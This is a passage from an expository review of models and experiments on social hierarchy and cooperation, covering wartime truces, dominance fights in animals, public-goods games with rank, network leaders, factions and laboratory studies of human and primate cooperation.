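A superior can also punish people for cooperating. On the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units often tacitly agreed to leave each other alone, and at Christmas 1914 some soldiers met between the lines to exchange gifts. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino, 2026) models such truces as a stag hunt between opposing units.

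Each of two units gets R if both hold their fire and P if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets V and the other gets S. R is larger than V, and P is larger than S, so each unit does best to do what the other does. The command then imposes a penalty e on units that hold their fire. A general truce is stable only if:

e < R − V

Even below that limit, a penalty makes truces more fragile. Units move towards peace only if the share already holding their fire is greater than:

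(e + P − S)/(R − V + P − S)

If R = 3, V = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, this share is 50% without a penalty and 75% with a penalty of 0.5. With a penalty of 1, no truce can last.

Without any penalty, the truce in this model depends on the assumption that R is larger than V. If attacking a passive enemy were more profitable than leaving it alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the truce would collapse.

The commander chooses the penalty e, and may benefit both from continued fighting and from exercising control. By Becchetti and colleagues' formula, a commander who gains nothing from the fighting prefers peace only if control is not too attractive in itself, although they state that he always prefers it. Suppose he gains nothing from the fighting, but a penalty of e brings him 2e in prestige or income, and enforcing it reduces his payoff by e²/2. He then prefers e = 2, which is above the limit of 1 in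 the example, so he destroys the truce.

An officer who court-martials soldiers for keeping a truce can solve a collective action problem within his army while preventing cooperation between the two armies. The soldiers cooperate with the enemy, but to their own army they are free riders who leave the fighting to others.

### Who restrains the punisher?

A ruler may also punish people who have cooperated fully. In Bone and colleagues' second experiment, strong players punished about 17% of the weak partners who had cooperated more than the strong players had. Such punishment weakens the incentive to cooperate, which depends on how much more often defectors are punished than cooperators.

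Hooper and colleagues' model shows how much injustice cooperation can survive. In a very large group, contributing costs a member almost 1 per round, and the fine is 1.5. If the ruler fines every defector in every round, and also a fraction h of the cooperators, contributing pays only if:

1.5(1 − h) > 1

The ruler can therefore fine up to a third of the cooperators each round before the rest would do better to defect. With the 3% tax used for the group of a hundred, members would still earn about 0.44 per round, more than in a group where nobody contributes. People may put up with a very unjust ruler because the alternative they can see is worse.

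Group members could replace the ruler, but this raises the second-order problem again. Suppose he takes an extra 0.1 from each of a hundred people in every round, and whoever starts a revolt to remove him would lose 2. The group would gain a net 8 in the first round alone, but the person who started the revolt would lose 2 and get back only 1 over ten rounds. Leaving is different because those who leave bear the loss and get the benefit themselves. This may be why easy exit restrains leaders so effectively in Powers and Lehmann's model.

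Voting is another option, since it requires little of each citizen. *Who controls the controller*, a model of a government and its officials, finds that politically active citizens can stop corruption from spreading if they make re-election depend on honesty.

Giving the authority more power can reduce cooperation. In the model from *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, central punishment stops working once some players can bribe the authority. Strengthening the authority then lowers cooperation further because it leaves no role for players who punish free riders themselves, whereas weakening it lets these peer punishers return and cooperation recover. But they still give up some of their own payoff to punish while others share the benefits, which is the problem that made a leader attractive.

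## Rank that is fought over

Most models of rank and cooperation start with some players already ranked above others. In animal groups, though, rank often comes from fighting, and people gain and lose it over their lives. A player who may soon be at the bottom has different reasons to cooperate from one who will always be at the top.

### How equals become ranked

When researchers separated a flock of hens and later reunited them, the birds' new ranks were only weakly related to their old ones, which suggests that rank doesn't simply reflect strength. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996) discuss this evidence in *Mathematical model of self-organizing hierarchies in animal societies* and propose that fights themselves can create the differences in rank. Each victory makes an animal more likely to win its next fight, and each defeat makes it more likely to lose, which biologists call winner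 and loser effects. In experiments on paper wasps, for example, a wasp's tendency to dominate others rose with the share of earlier fights it had won. Even if all animals start out equal, one wins the first fight by luck, and the feedback can enlarge that advantage.

Forgetting works against the feedback, because old victories gradually stop counting. Lacasa and Luque (2005), in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, put the model in a form simple enough to show which effect is stronger. In their standard case, a winner's status rises by 1 and a loser's falls by 1. After each round, everyone's status shrinks towards zero by a fraction µ. A player whose status is D higher than the opponent's wins with probability:

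1/(1 + exp(−D))

In a large population, equality breaks down if a player's chance of fighting in a given round is greater than 2µ/(1 − µ), which is 22% when µ is 0.1. Suppose one player's status is 0.1 above everyone else's. She wins 52.5% of her fights, so each fight raises her status by 0.05 on average, while forgetting removes about 0.01 per round. If she is certain to fight, her lead grows to an average of 0.135 after one round. If her chance of fighting is 10%, it shrinks to an average of 0.0945.

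Players stay equal even if they fight constantly, provided they forget more than a third of their status per round. However, if a defeat lowers status by twice as much as a victory raises it, hierarchy forms once players fight in 15% of rounds. According to *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies*, the change from equality to hierarchy can be gradual or abrupt, depending on how strongly past results decide the next fight.

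A hierarchy that looks settled may still be changing. *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies* (Hickey and Davidsen, 2017) models fights in which the loser gives a fixed fraction of its status to the winner. Status either settles into a stable distribution or ends up almost entirely with one individual, depending on the size of this fraction and how much advantage the higher-ranked fighter has. Before one individual ends up with nearly all the status, the population can stay in an intermediate state for so long that it appears stable.

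### What a hierarchy needs in order to form

Fights in these models redistribute status but do no damage. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) adds injuries that weaken an animal in later fights and make it more likely to die. The simulated animals live in groups of eight and learn from experience when to attack and when to submit. In nearly all pairs, the first contest settled which animal was dominant, so most of the damage came early in the season.

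When Leimar and Bshary removed both penalties for fighting from their model, no hierarchy formed. A dominance relationship requires one animal to give in, which benefits it only if continuing to fight would be worse. Without injuries, the animals kept fighting, and the strong had no more offspring than the weak.

Animals in the middle ranks usually fought most, but those at the bottom often took the most damage, since a weak animal loses more condition in each round against a strong one. Total fighting increased when more reproduction depended on rank and when more of that reproduction went to those at the top. The exception was a group where only the top-ranked animal gained from dominance and the others could have many of their offspring without it. There, low-ranked animals gave up after a few early defeats, which Leimar and Bshary call an opt-out loser effect.

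High-ranked animals can also harm others after the fighting is over. In *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (2022), the same two researchers let dominant animals interfere with the mating or feeding of those below them. Strong interference evolved when a group produced a fixed number of offspring, because a dominant animal gained by keeping the others from breeding. When each animal's offspring depended only on the resources it got for itself, holding others back brought little benefit, and interference almost disappeared. If injuries also made animals worse parents in this second case, they fought about a tenth as much as animals in groups with a fixed number of offspring where injuries did not affect parenting.

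Inherited differences can also produce a hierarchy without any winner effect. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) look for the minimal conditions for this. Their agents gather food in groups of three. The most able of the three is the most likely to become the group's speaker, and more able agents get more food and have more offspring. Mao and Tino measure hierarchy by how consistently influence flows in one direction, on a scale where 0 is a perfectly layered network and values near 1 indicate hardly any order.

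The size of mutations mattered much more than how different the agents were at the start. With small mutations, the measure stayed above 0.9. With mutations at least ten times as large, it reliably fell below 0.45, while intermediate mutations produced a hierarchy in only some runs. The inheritance rule probably explains this. An offspring's ability is close to that of its abler parent. For example, parents with abilities of 100 and 102 have a child with an ability of 101.9 before mutation. The initial differences therefore disappear within a few generations, and only mutation can replace them.

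Artificial agents can also learn a hierarchy. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents on the game of Chicken, which ranks its four payoffs in the same order as the snowdrift game. The populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, nearly all without cycles (in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A). Hierarchies formed only when agents could recognise their opponents. When two trained agents joined four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically learned about 80% of the dominance relationships that agents in their positions had in the trained pair's old group.

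These studies measure hierarchy but leave open whether it makes groups more cooperative. Mao and Tino's agents automatically gather food together whenever they are hungry and have partners and food nearby, so none can free ride. In Chicken, a settled hierarchy helps a pair avoid the worst outcome, in which each gets −10, but it does so through rather one-sided coordination, with one agent getting 5 and the other −2. Studying hierarchy's effect on cooperation requires a model in which the same players both fight for rank and decide whether to contribute.

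### Producing together, then fighting over the product

Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, combine the feedback from fights with a public good. They simulate 500 groups of n members, all with a score of 0 at first. A round has three steps:

1. Each member decides whether to contribute, at a cost of 1. Everyone in the group then receives the group's total effort divided by the average total effort of all groups. If a group has six contributors and the average is four, each member gets 1.5.
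2. Members fight in pairs, about twice per round each. The one with the higher score wins 90% of the time. The winner takes the loser's latest payoff and gains a point, while the loser's score falls by a point.
3. Three quarters of the members reconsider whether to contribute. They choose what gives them the higher utility if the others act as before, apart from occasional random choices.

After 40 rounds the members reproduce. Groups that made more effort leave more descendant groups, and richer members have more offspring within their group. The offspring inherit one trait, η, which measures how far a person has internalised the norm to cooperate. At η = 0 people care only about payoffs, and at η = 1 only about following the norm. The simulations start with η between 0 and 0.05.

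A member's utility depends on the expected payoff π, the score r, and x, which is 1 for contributing and 0 for free riding. With the value of following the norm set to 1, as in the main simulations, it is:

u = (1 − η)F(r)π + ηx, where F(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r/2))

The factor F(r) reflects the risk of being robbed. A player with a high score gives her payoff nearly full weight because she expects to keep it, while a player with a very low score gives hers almost none.

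With unlimited scores and groups of eight, about half of the population cooperated, all of them in the lower half of the ranking. Those who won early fights stayed on top for life, contributed nothing and became rich. Lozano and colleagues describe this as one half of the population oppressing the other. The norm hardly spread, because the people at the bottom who might have passed it on had few children.

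They explain the contributions of the low-ranked as self-interest: these players must produce something to have any chance of keeping it. The utility function suggests a different reason. If the average group has four contributors, contributing costs 1 and adds only 0.25 to one's own payoff. F(r) shrinks this loss for low-ranked players but never turns it into a gain, so someone with no norm at all would never choose to contribute. A player contributes only if:

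η > 0.75 × (1 − η)F(r)

This gives the following thresholds:

| Score | Weight on payoffs, F | η needed to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| −4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The winner of a fight takes the loser's payoff after costs, so a player who is certain to lose ends the round with nothing whether he contributed or not. Players at the bottom expect to lose, so even a very faint sense of duty is enough to make them contribute.

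### When nobody stays on top

The outcome changed when Lozano and colleagues limited scores to the range from 0 to n, or let them fade over time. These are the results for both group sizes:

| Scores | Group size | Cooperation | Norm internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 8 | About 50% | Very little |
| Unlimited | 24 | Rises to about 90% in each generation, then falls to about 50% | Very little |
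| Limited to 0–n | 8 | 70–90% | About 0.4 on average |
| Limited to 0–n | 24 | Rises in each generation, then falls close to 50% | Lower, but more than with unlimited scores |
| Fading by at least half per round | 8 | Almost complete | Similar to limited scores |
| Fading by at least half per round | 24 | Very high | Little |

With limited scores, most members end up at the very top or bottom. Luck decides fights between members with equal scores, so a few defeats can send someone from the top to the bottom. Lozano and colleagues think the norm spreads in small groups because of this mobility. Nearly everyone spends part of life at the bottom, where people tend to cooperate, and differences in wealth are too small for free riders at the top to have many more children. Groups of 24 have more steps between top and bottom and less movement, and high-ranked members go back to free riding.

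Mobility is a plausible explanation, but the limits also change how much the lowest-ranked players weigh their payoffs. Because scores can no longer fall below 0, these players give their payoffs a weight of 0.5 instead of almost nothing. They now need an η of at least 0.27 to contribute, so a group can only be cooperative if its members have internalised the norm. Competition between groups can then favour the norm, whereas with unlimited scores low-ranked players contribute even if they have barely internalised it. Limiting scores to a range from −4 to 4 could separate the two effects, because it would leave mobility as it was but lower the η that the lowest-ranked players need to 0.08.

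The result for fading scores in large groups is harder to explain. Most players in these groups have scores near 0, so according to the utility function they should need an η of about 0.3 to contribute. Yet cooperation was very high with little internalisation. Lozano and colleagues point out that fights hardly matter when most players are equal, which explains the weak norm but not the cooperation.

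They did vary many other settings, including the benefit of cooperation and the higher-ranked fighter's chance of winning, and found that hierarchy and cooperation coexisted over a wide range of values. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of values.

### Why the low-ranked contribute here

In Gavrilets and Fortunato's contests between groups, high-ranked members did most of the work and low-ranked members free-rode. Lozano and colleagues' groups also compete, but they found the reverse when scores were unlimited.

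The two models differ in what a high-ranked player gets for her own effort. In the contests, her share is fixed, so she profits directly from making her group more successful. In the fighting model, everyone first gets the same amount, and a strong player can then take others' payoffs whether or not she has worked.

For a rough comparison, take a player in a group of eight who contributes one more unit at a cost of 1. For the contests, the figures use the shares and efforts of the earlier example with eight ranks. For the fighting model, they assume four contributors in the average group, a top player who wins both of her fights, and a bottom player who loses:

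| | Top player's net gain | Bottom player's net gain | What can make contributing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | −0.31 | −0.91 | The group's survival |
| Output decided by fights | −0.25 | 0 | The norm to cooperate |

In both models, contributors get back less than they put in, and the individuals who contribute are those who lose least by it. They are the high-ranked when shares are fixed and the low-ranked, who have nothing left to lose, when rank is fought over.

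The top player's gain in the fighting model may look surprisingly close to her gain with fixed shares. Her contribution adds 0.25 to everyone's payoff, and she collects this amount from her own share and from each of the two people she defeats. But the utility function does not include what she may win in fights, so she chooses as if contributing would reduce her payoff by almost 0.75.

Whether high-ranked players contribute also depends on how they make decisions. In the contests, the effort for each rank evolves, and groups with idle leaders tend to die out, which selects against idleness at the top. Lozano and colleagues' players instead choose in every round, without considering their group's survival. If high-ranked players inherited their level of effort, some might contribute even when rank is fought over.

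### Leaders who keep their partners

Players can also rise in rank by attracting partners, without fighting anyone. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) studies the simplified prisoner's dilemma on a network that changes as people play. The network has 10,000 players, with an average of eight partners each. Each player copies the neighbour with the highest total earnings, unless the player's own total is higher. A player who copies a defector may also drop that neighbour and link to a random player instead.

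Under this rule, defectors abandon one another because two defectors earn nothing together. A cooperator can't leave a defector who exploits her unless she starts to defect too. The rule greatly increased cooperation, even though it seems to favor defectors by letting them search for new victims. On a fixed network, cooperation fell as the temptation T rose and almost vanished at about T = 1.75. With changing partners, it stayed above 90% for every T tested between 1 and 2.

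Successful defectors lose partners because their victims copy them and then move away. Cooperators keep their partners and gain new ones among the defectors looking for new links. A defector who happens to link to a very successful cooperator is likely to copy her, and then adds to her payoff.

Three roles develop among players who were alike at the start. Leaders are cooperators who earn more than all their neighbours. Conformists, the large majority, are cooperators who copy somebody richer. Exploiters are defectors whose partners all cooperate. An exploiter survives if each of its partners also has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the exploiter does. For example, an exploiter with six partners earns 10.5 at T = 1.75, so each partner needs a cooperating neighbour with at least 11 cooperating partners.

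The resulting society was cooperative but unequal. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, could be twice as high as in a random network. Exploiters earned more than cooperators on average, although the richest players were cooperators. In one simulation, about half the population followed a single leader, directly or through others.

Such a society depends heavily on its leaders. When Eguíluz and colleagues forced the top leader to defect, its followers copied it, then their followers did, and cooperation collapsed across most of the network before later recovering under a new structure. Similar crises occurred without outside interference while the network was still forming.

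The figure of 90% also leaves out the runs in which cooperation died out for good. At T = 1.6 with slowly changing partners, this happened in 6% of runs with 10,000 players but in 80% of runs with 1,000. A thousand people is a large community by most human standards, so the mechanism may be less dependable than the main result suggests.

The leaders' position, like that of hubs in many cases, also depends on players comparing total payoffs. If players compared average payoffs per partner, no cooperator could earn more than 1, while an exploiter would earn T from every partner. The exploiter's partners would all copy him, and the stable mixture of leaders, conformists and exploiters could not exist. Eguíluz and colleagues mentioned this alternative but did not test it.

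### Factions that can bend the rules

Whole groups also compete for rank, and those that win may use their power to make the next contest easier to win. *The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society* (Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets, 2021) models groups whose members each decide whether to contribute to their own group's production. Each group then either keeps what it has produced or pools it with other groups to produce something larger, which they divide in proportion to their political power. Villages in the Moche Valley of Peru, for instance, built irrigation canals together but competed for control of them.

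After that, the groups compete for power. Each makes a political effort of:

resources × (1 − ε + ε × current power)

A group's new power is its share of the total effort. The incumbency parameter ε measures how much a group's existing power helps it gain more. It is near 0 where courts, elections and other checks prevent the powerful from rigging the contest, and near 1 where nothing prevents them.

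Suppose two groups hold 60% and 40% of the power and their only resources are their shares of the pooled product. After three rounds, the stronger group still has 60% if ε is 0, but it has 72% if ε is 0.5 and 96% if ε is 1. This is the same winner effect seen in hens, but between factions. In the full model, every member also has some income of their own, which makes groups of equal size more equal and slows the process.

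Weaker groups stop cooperating as more powerful groups take a larger share. With the values from Tverskoi and colleagues' main simulations, suppose two of the ten members in each of eight groups contribute. Each group then produces 57, and pooling the work of all eight yields 721, or 90 per group if power is equal. But a group with less than 8% of the power would get less than the 57 it could have kept, so it leaves.

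In the simulations too, fewer groups pooled their production as ε increased, until only one was left. Raising the potential benefit of pooling reliably encouraged it only where checks on power were strong. At intermediate values of ε, a larger benefit attracted more groups up to a point, then the coalition shrank to a single member, probably because the extra wealth made the strongest group too powerful. Checks on power therefore promoted both equality and cooperation between groups.

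However, among groups of the same size, output was highest when all members pooled but one was dominant and made an unusually large effort, rather than when all were perfectly equal. Top-ranked members make a similarly large effort when they receive a fixed larger share.

Even with strong checks, the dominant position could, under some conditions, pass from one group to another while all groups went on pooling. Tverskoi and colleagues compare this to changes of government in a democracy. With weaker checks, one group could stay dominant while the weakest members of the coalition repeatedly left and came back. Their departure reduced the common product, and therefore the leader's power, until rejoining became worthwhile.

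Tverskoi and colleagues cite Botswana as a real case of strong checks. Its tribes had institutions for settling conflicts before colonial rule and largely kept them, and income per head later grew much faster there than in most of Africa. This fits the model, though one country is weak evidence about causes. Another limitation is that ε is fixed in the model. A faction that already dominates would gain by weakening the courts or changing the election rules, and stopping it would itself be a collective action problem for the other factions.

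## Experiments on rank and cooperation in people

The models differ on whether high-ranked or low-ranked individuals contribute more. Experiments can show how people respond to rank, although each gives high-ranked participants only one or two of the advantages that high rank brings in the models.

### When the higher-ranked player divides the reward

In many experiments with primates, two animals have to work together to reach food that isn't divided between them in advance. Chimpanzees, which have steep hierarchies, tend to do badly at this, presumably because a low-ranked animal expects its partner to take everything. Cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys with relaxed hierarchies, cooperate more readily. Cronin, Acheson and colleagues (2015) adapted the task for people in *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation*.

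Participants played in groups of ten. In some groups, people earned their ranks through a quiz, arithmetic and the video game Tetris. In others they received ranks at random, and control groups had no ranks. Everyone then played one round with each of the other nine members, knowing that partner's rank if the group had ranks.

In each round, both partners had 20 units and decided at the same time how many to put into a common pot. If the pot reached 20 units, it became 40; otherwise, they lost what they had put in. The higher-ranked partner then proposed how to divide the 40 units. If the other partner refused, a lottery gave all 40 to one of them, with better odds for the higher-ranked partner. Control pairs also had a proposer, but their lottery gave both partners equal odds. Of the 240 participants, 180 played the whole game and the rest went straight to dividing a pot.

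Pairs without ranks reached the threshold more often than pairs with ranks, and the gap grew over the nine rounds. Ranks lowered success equally whether they were earned or random. Lower-ranked partners contributed less as the rounds went on, while higher-ranked partners contributed more, but often not enough to make up the shortfall. The further apart two partners were in rank, the less the lower-ranked one contributed and the more the higher-ranked one did.

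The lottery explains part of this, because it determines what a lower-ranked player can expect from the pot. Suppose that both partners put in 10 units. Compared with keeping all 20, their average gains follow from the odds that Cronin and colleagues used:

| Difference in rank | Pairs in a group of ten | Lower-ranked partner's chance in the lottery | His gain | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
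| 2–3 | 15 | 40% | 6 | 14 |
| 4–5 | 11 | 30% | 2 | 18 |
| 6–7 | 7 | 20% | −2 | 22 |
| 8–9 | 3 | 10% | −6 | 26 |

Equal contributions would leave the lower-ranked partner worse off in only 10 of the 45 pairs. In the other 35, a selfish player who expected his partner to put in 10 units would do well to match her if he didn't mind the risk. Many players probably did mind, since contributing meant giving up units for certain in return for a chance at the pot. Some may also have disliked the inequality. Cronin and colleagues point out that a low-ranked player can reduce it, at his own expense, by refusing to invest.

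The higher-ranked partner could have made every pair succeed by contributing all 20 units herself. She would have broken even with a partner one rank below her and gained 16 on average with a partner eight or nine ranks below. In Gavrilets and Fortunato's model, the members with the largest shares do more than make up for those who withdraw. In the experiment, higher-ranked players did contribute more than lower-ranked players, but total contributions fell. One likely reason is that players never learned how much their partner had contributed, so a higher-ranked player could not tell how much she needed to add.

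### Rank or control of the reward?

Rank in this experiment determined who proposed the division and who had the better odds if the partners disagreed. We therefore can't tell from the result whether people dislike cooperating with a superior or only with someone who can take most of the reward. A treatment with visible ranks and a fair lottery would separate these two explanations.

Two results suggest that the reward explains the drop in cooperation. Ranks assigned at random lowered cooperation as much as earned ranks did. Lower-ranked players also contributed more when the lottery gave them better odds, though this could also be because the difference in standing was smaller.

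People seem to have treated the division as separate from the joint investment. Proposers offered less to partners ranked far below them, regardless of how much either partner had invested. Offers were about the same when pairs skipped the joint investment. Proposers offered the lowest-ranked partners more than the lottery was worth to them, but these partners wanted even more.

A recent study of monkeys suggests that a steep hierarchy need not prevent cooperation if no individual can seize the whole reward. In *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026) tested six species of macaque. Two monkeys had to pull both ends of a string at the same time to bring food within reach, and the apparatus had a separate food tray at each end. The groups' success rates ranged from 8% to 61% and were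 higher in the more despotic species.

The monkeys, however, cooperated mainly with relatives and with partners that tolerated them near food. Among monkeys that had learned the task, 32% of the possible pairs in the most despotic species cooperated at least once, compared with 89% in the most egalitarian. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' simulations, steep hierarchies led to fewer but more stable bonds, mostly between animals of similar rank.

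Strauss and Shizuka describe evidence from chimpanzees, bonobos and tamarins that species which share rewards more equally are more likely to cooperate. The macaque result is compatible with this if cooperation depends on how animals divide the food rather than on how steep their hierarchy is. But the macaques could also choose their partners, whereas Cronin and colleagues' participants had to play with everyone, including people who ranked far above them. A monkey that avoids the animals most likely to take its food may cooperate well with the rest. *Personality heterophily and friendship as drivers for successful cooperation* reports another primate experiment with free choice of partners, in which animals of similar rank were more successful together.

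The comparison between species rests on only nine groups of macaques. The usual classification of species as despotic or egalitarian was only weakly related to how steep these groups' hierarchies were.

### Rank as a record of past conduct

In *Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games*, Antonioni, Pereda and colleagues (2018) removed the higher-ranked player's control over the reward. They ran 11 sessions with 24 people each. In eight sessions, participants first played 15 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 10 points per round, and the group's contributions were doubled and then split equally among its members.

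Participants received one of four ranks, from A to D. In "selfish" sessions, rank depended on a person's own earnings in the public goods game. In "collaborative" sessions, it depended mainly on the earnings of the whole group. In the three remaining sessions, participants did not play the public goods game and received ranks at random.

Participants then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of five partners in turn. A player earned 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. These payoffs were multiplied by five for a player at rank A, four at B, three at C and two at D. A high rank therefore increased a player's own earnings but gave her no extra control over her partner's.

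People contributed more to the public good when their group's earnings decided their rank. In the prisoner's dilemmas, they cooperated least after the selfish contest, while the collaborative and random sessions did not differ significantly. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen pair from a collaborative session cooperated more than one from a selfish session about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other figures below also follow from the published counts and test statistics:

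| | Selfish | Collaborative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decided rank | Own earnings | Group earnings | Chance |
| Participants | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| Share who practically never cooperated | 45% | 29% | 28% |
| Extra cooperation between partners of equal rank, in percentage points | Under 1 | About 4 | About 8 |

Antonioni and colleagues think that participants treated rank as a record of past conduct. When three people contribute everything and a fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 25 points per round and the others earn 15 each. In a selfish session, a high rank was therefore a warning that someone might have been a free rider. In a collaborative session, it showed that someone came from a group whose members had contributed a lot.

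Rank was far from a perfect record of how people had behaved. Four people who all contribute everything earn 20 points each, so a generous member of a generous group could also hold rank A in a selfish session. Four free riders earn only 10 points each and would rank near the bottom, where others might mistake them for victims.

Participants tended to cooperate more with high-ranked partners in collaborative sessions and with low-ranked partners in selfish ones, whatever their own rank, but the statistics are less clear than that pattern suggests. Antonioni and colleagues scored how much each person favoured high-ranked partners and reported the skewness of these scores, which was 0.33 in collaborative sessions and −0.10 in selfish ones. It was −0.51 in random sessions, even though rank there was not based on past conduct. They note that scores in the random sessions were more tightly clustered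 around zero.

Reputation also doesn't fully explain why cooperation was lower overall after the selfish contest. If people only used rank to tell cooperators from free riders, the low-ranked should have received more cooperation and the high-ranked less, with no obvious effect on the average. The contest itself may have put people in a competitive mood that carried into the next game. One could test this by openly reassigning ranks at random after the selfish contest. If cooperation stayed low, reputation could not be the reason.

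Cronin and colleagues had found that random ranks harmed cooperation as much as earned ones, and Antonioni and colleagues included random ranks partly to see whether this would hold in their game. It did not, and cooperation was higher with random ranks than after the selfish contest. The two results are compatible because, in the earlier experiment, a high rank gave its holder the same control over the reward whether it was random or earned, and a good score at Tetris is a poor predictor of whether someone will cooperate.

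The title of the 2018 paper claims that a collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation, but the experiment had no treatment without ranks for comparison. The closest substitute is the games between partners of equal rank. People cooperated more in these than in unequal games, in both the collaborative and the random sessions. So unequal pay seems to lower cooperation somewhat even when nobody has power over anyone else, probably because people compared their earnings, as in Beckenkamp and colleagues' experiment. The random sessions also used a different pool of volunteers about six months later, so the comparison between selfish and collaborative sessions is more reliable than comparisons with the random sessions.

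### Competing for rank

In these experiments, ranks stayed fixed once people began to play in pairs. *Experimental evidence suggests that high-ranked individuals exploit low-ranked ones but cooperate more*, by Lozano, Antonioni and Sánchez, reports an experiment in which ranks can change. It is based on the model in which players first decide whether to contribute to a public good and then fight over the proceeds, which changes their ranks. But in the experiment, players can choose whether to fight their randomly assigned partner, after seeing the partner's rank and whether the partner has just contributed.

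People fought more when ranks had an effect than in a baseline treatment where ranks were hidden and had no effect. High-ranked players started more fights than low-ranked ones, but they also contributed more often. Players were more likely to attack those who had not contributed. According to the published version, *On the interplay of hierarchies, conflicts, and cooperation* (2023), stable hierarchies could form while cooperation remained high.

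That paper describes the results as agreeing with earlier models. The results and the models both show that hierarchy and cooperation can exist together, but in the original model with unlimited scores, high-ranked players contributed nothing while low-ranked players contributed. Participants' ability to choose their fights probably explains much of the difference. The model's players fought whether or not their opponent had contributed, whereas participants could use fights to punish free riders, so contributing gave them some protection.

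This also makes it hard to tell whether rank affects cooperation or cooperation affects rank. If people mostly attack free riders, free riders lose more fights and fall in rank, and contributors end up near the top. High-ranked players would then cooperate more often even if rank had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Assigning some people a high rank at the start would show whether they contribute more because of it.

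Competition for rank seems to help cooperation when people win rank by contributing, as in the public goods game of Antonioni and colleagues, where points were worth no money and people played only for rank. van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2014) report a similar effect in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*. Their participants chose whom to link to as well as how much to provide, and competition for status encouraged a central player to provide more for the whole group. The incentive is reversed in the game used in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, where cooperating raises the group's earnings but lowers a player's own chance of winning the best-paid position.

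### Do people copy the high-ranked?

None of these experiments tests the lattice models' assumption that people copy a high-ranked neighbour more readily than her payoff warrants. Participants knew their partners' ranks, but they did not choose among visible role models with different ranks and earnings.

Other public goods experiments provide some evidence of copying. In *Cooperation and status in organizations*, Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010) put one member of each four-person group in a central position, where she could see the other three and they could see her. The position went to the person with either the highest or the lowest score on a trivia quiz. Eckel and colleagues found that others paid more attention to high-status players and mimicked them more systematically. Kumru and Vesterlund varied the order in which people of high and low status gave, and found that low-status followers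 were likely to mimic high-status donors. This could be one reason fundraisers often approach prominent people first.

These findings support the idea of prestige, since a quiz score doesn't let anyone force others to follow. They fit the Big Man model of Henrich and colleagues better than the lattice models, because followers respond to what a leader contributes rather than how much she earns. But they cover only part of that model's mechanism, since a follower who matches a leader's donation may go back to her old habits the next day.

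Experiments could test the lattice models more closely by showing participants several neighbours' strategies, earnings and ranks before each decision. Experimenters could then estimate the rank weight α from how often participants copy a high-ranked neighbour who earns less than they do. They could also check whether rank multiplies the neighbour's payoff, as Liang and colleagues assume, or makes participants more likely to copy the neighbour regardless of her earnings.

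### What a session in the laboratory leaves out

Antonioni and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and a half, which is long enough for people to learn. The low-ranked participants who contributed less from round to round may have been learning. But nobody reproduced during the sessions, and groups with idle leaders did not die out, though such groups tend to die out in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model. Experimenters could imitate this extinction by dissolving the least successful groups and letting the remaining groups recruit their members.

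The experiments also do not settle Colnaghi and colleagues' claim that power over a partner's reward undermines reciprocity. Partners in Cronin and colleagues' game met only once, so they could not reciprocate. Antonioni and colleagues' partners met for ten rounds, but rank gave them no special power. Because payoffs depended on the recipient's rank, low-ranked players could raise high-ranked partners' payoffs by more than those partners could raise theirs. A player at rank D who cooperated with a partner at rank A gave up 2 points to raise the partner's payoff by 10, while the partner gave up 5 points to raise the D player's payoff by 4.

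Studies of whether high-ranking people cooperate more have produced inconsistent results. In the experiment from *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, high- and low-ranked participants contributed similar percentages of what they had, and the paper cites earlier findings in both directions. The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* also reached no clear conclusion about social status. In some of the studies it covers, low-status participants contributed less in absolute terms but a larger fraction of their resources, while in others wealthier people cooperated more. The review's definition of status differences includes unequal resources, unequal benefits from cooperation and different social backgrounds. The models predict different effects for some of these advantages, so an average over all of them would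 be hard to interpret even if the studies agreed.
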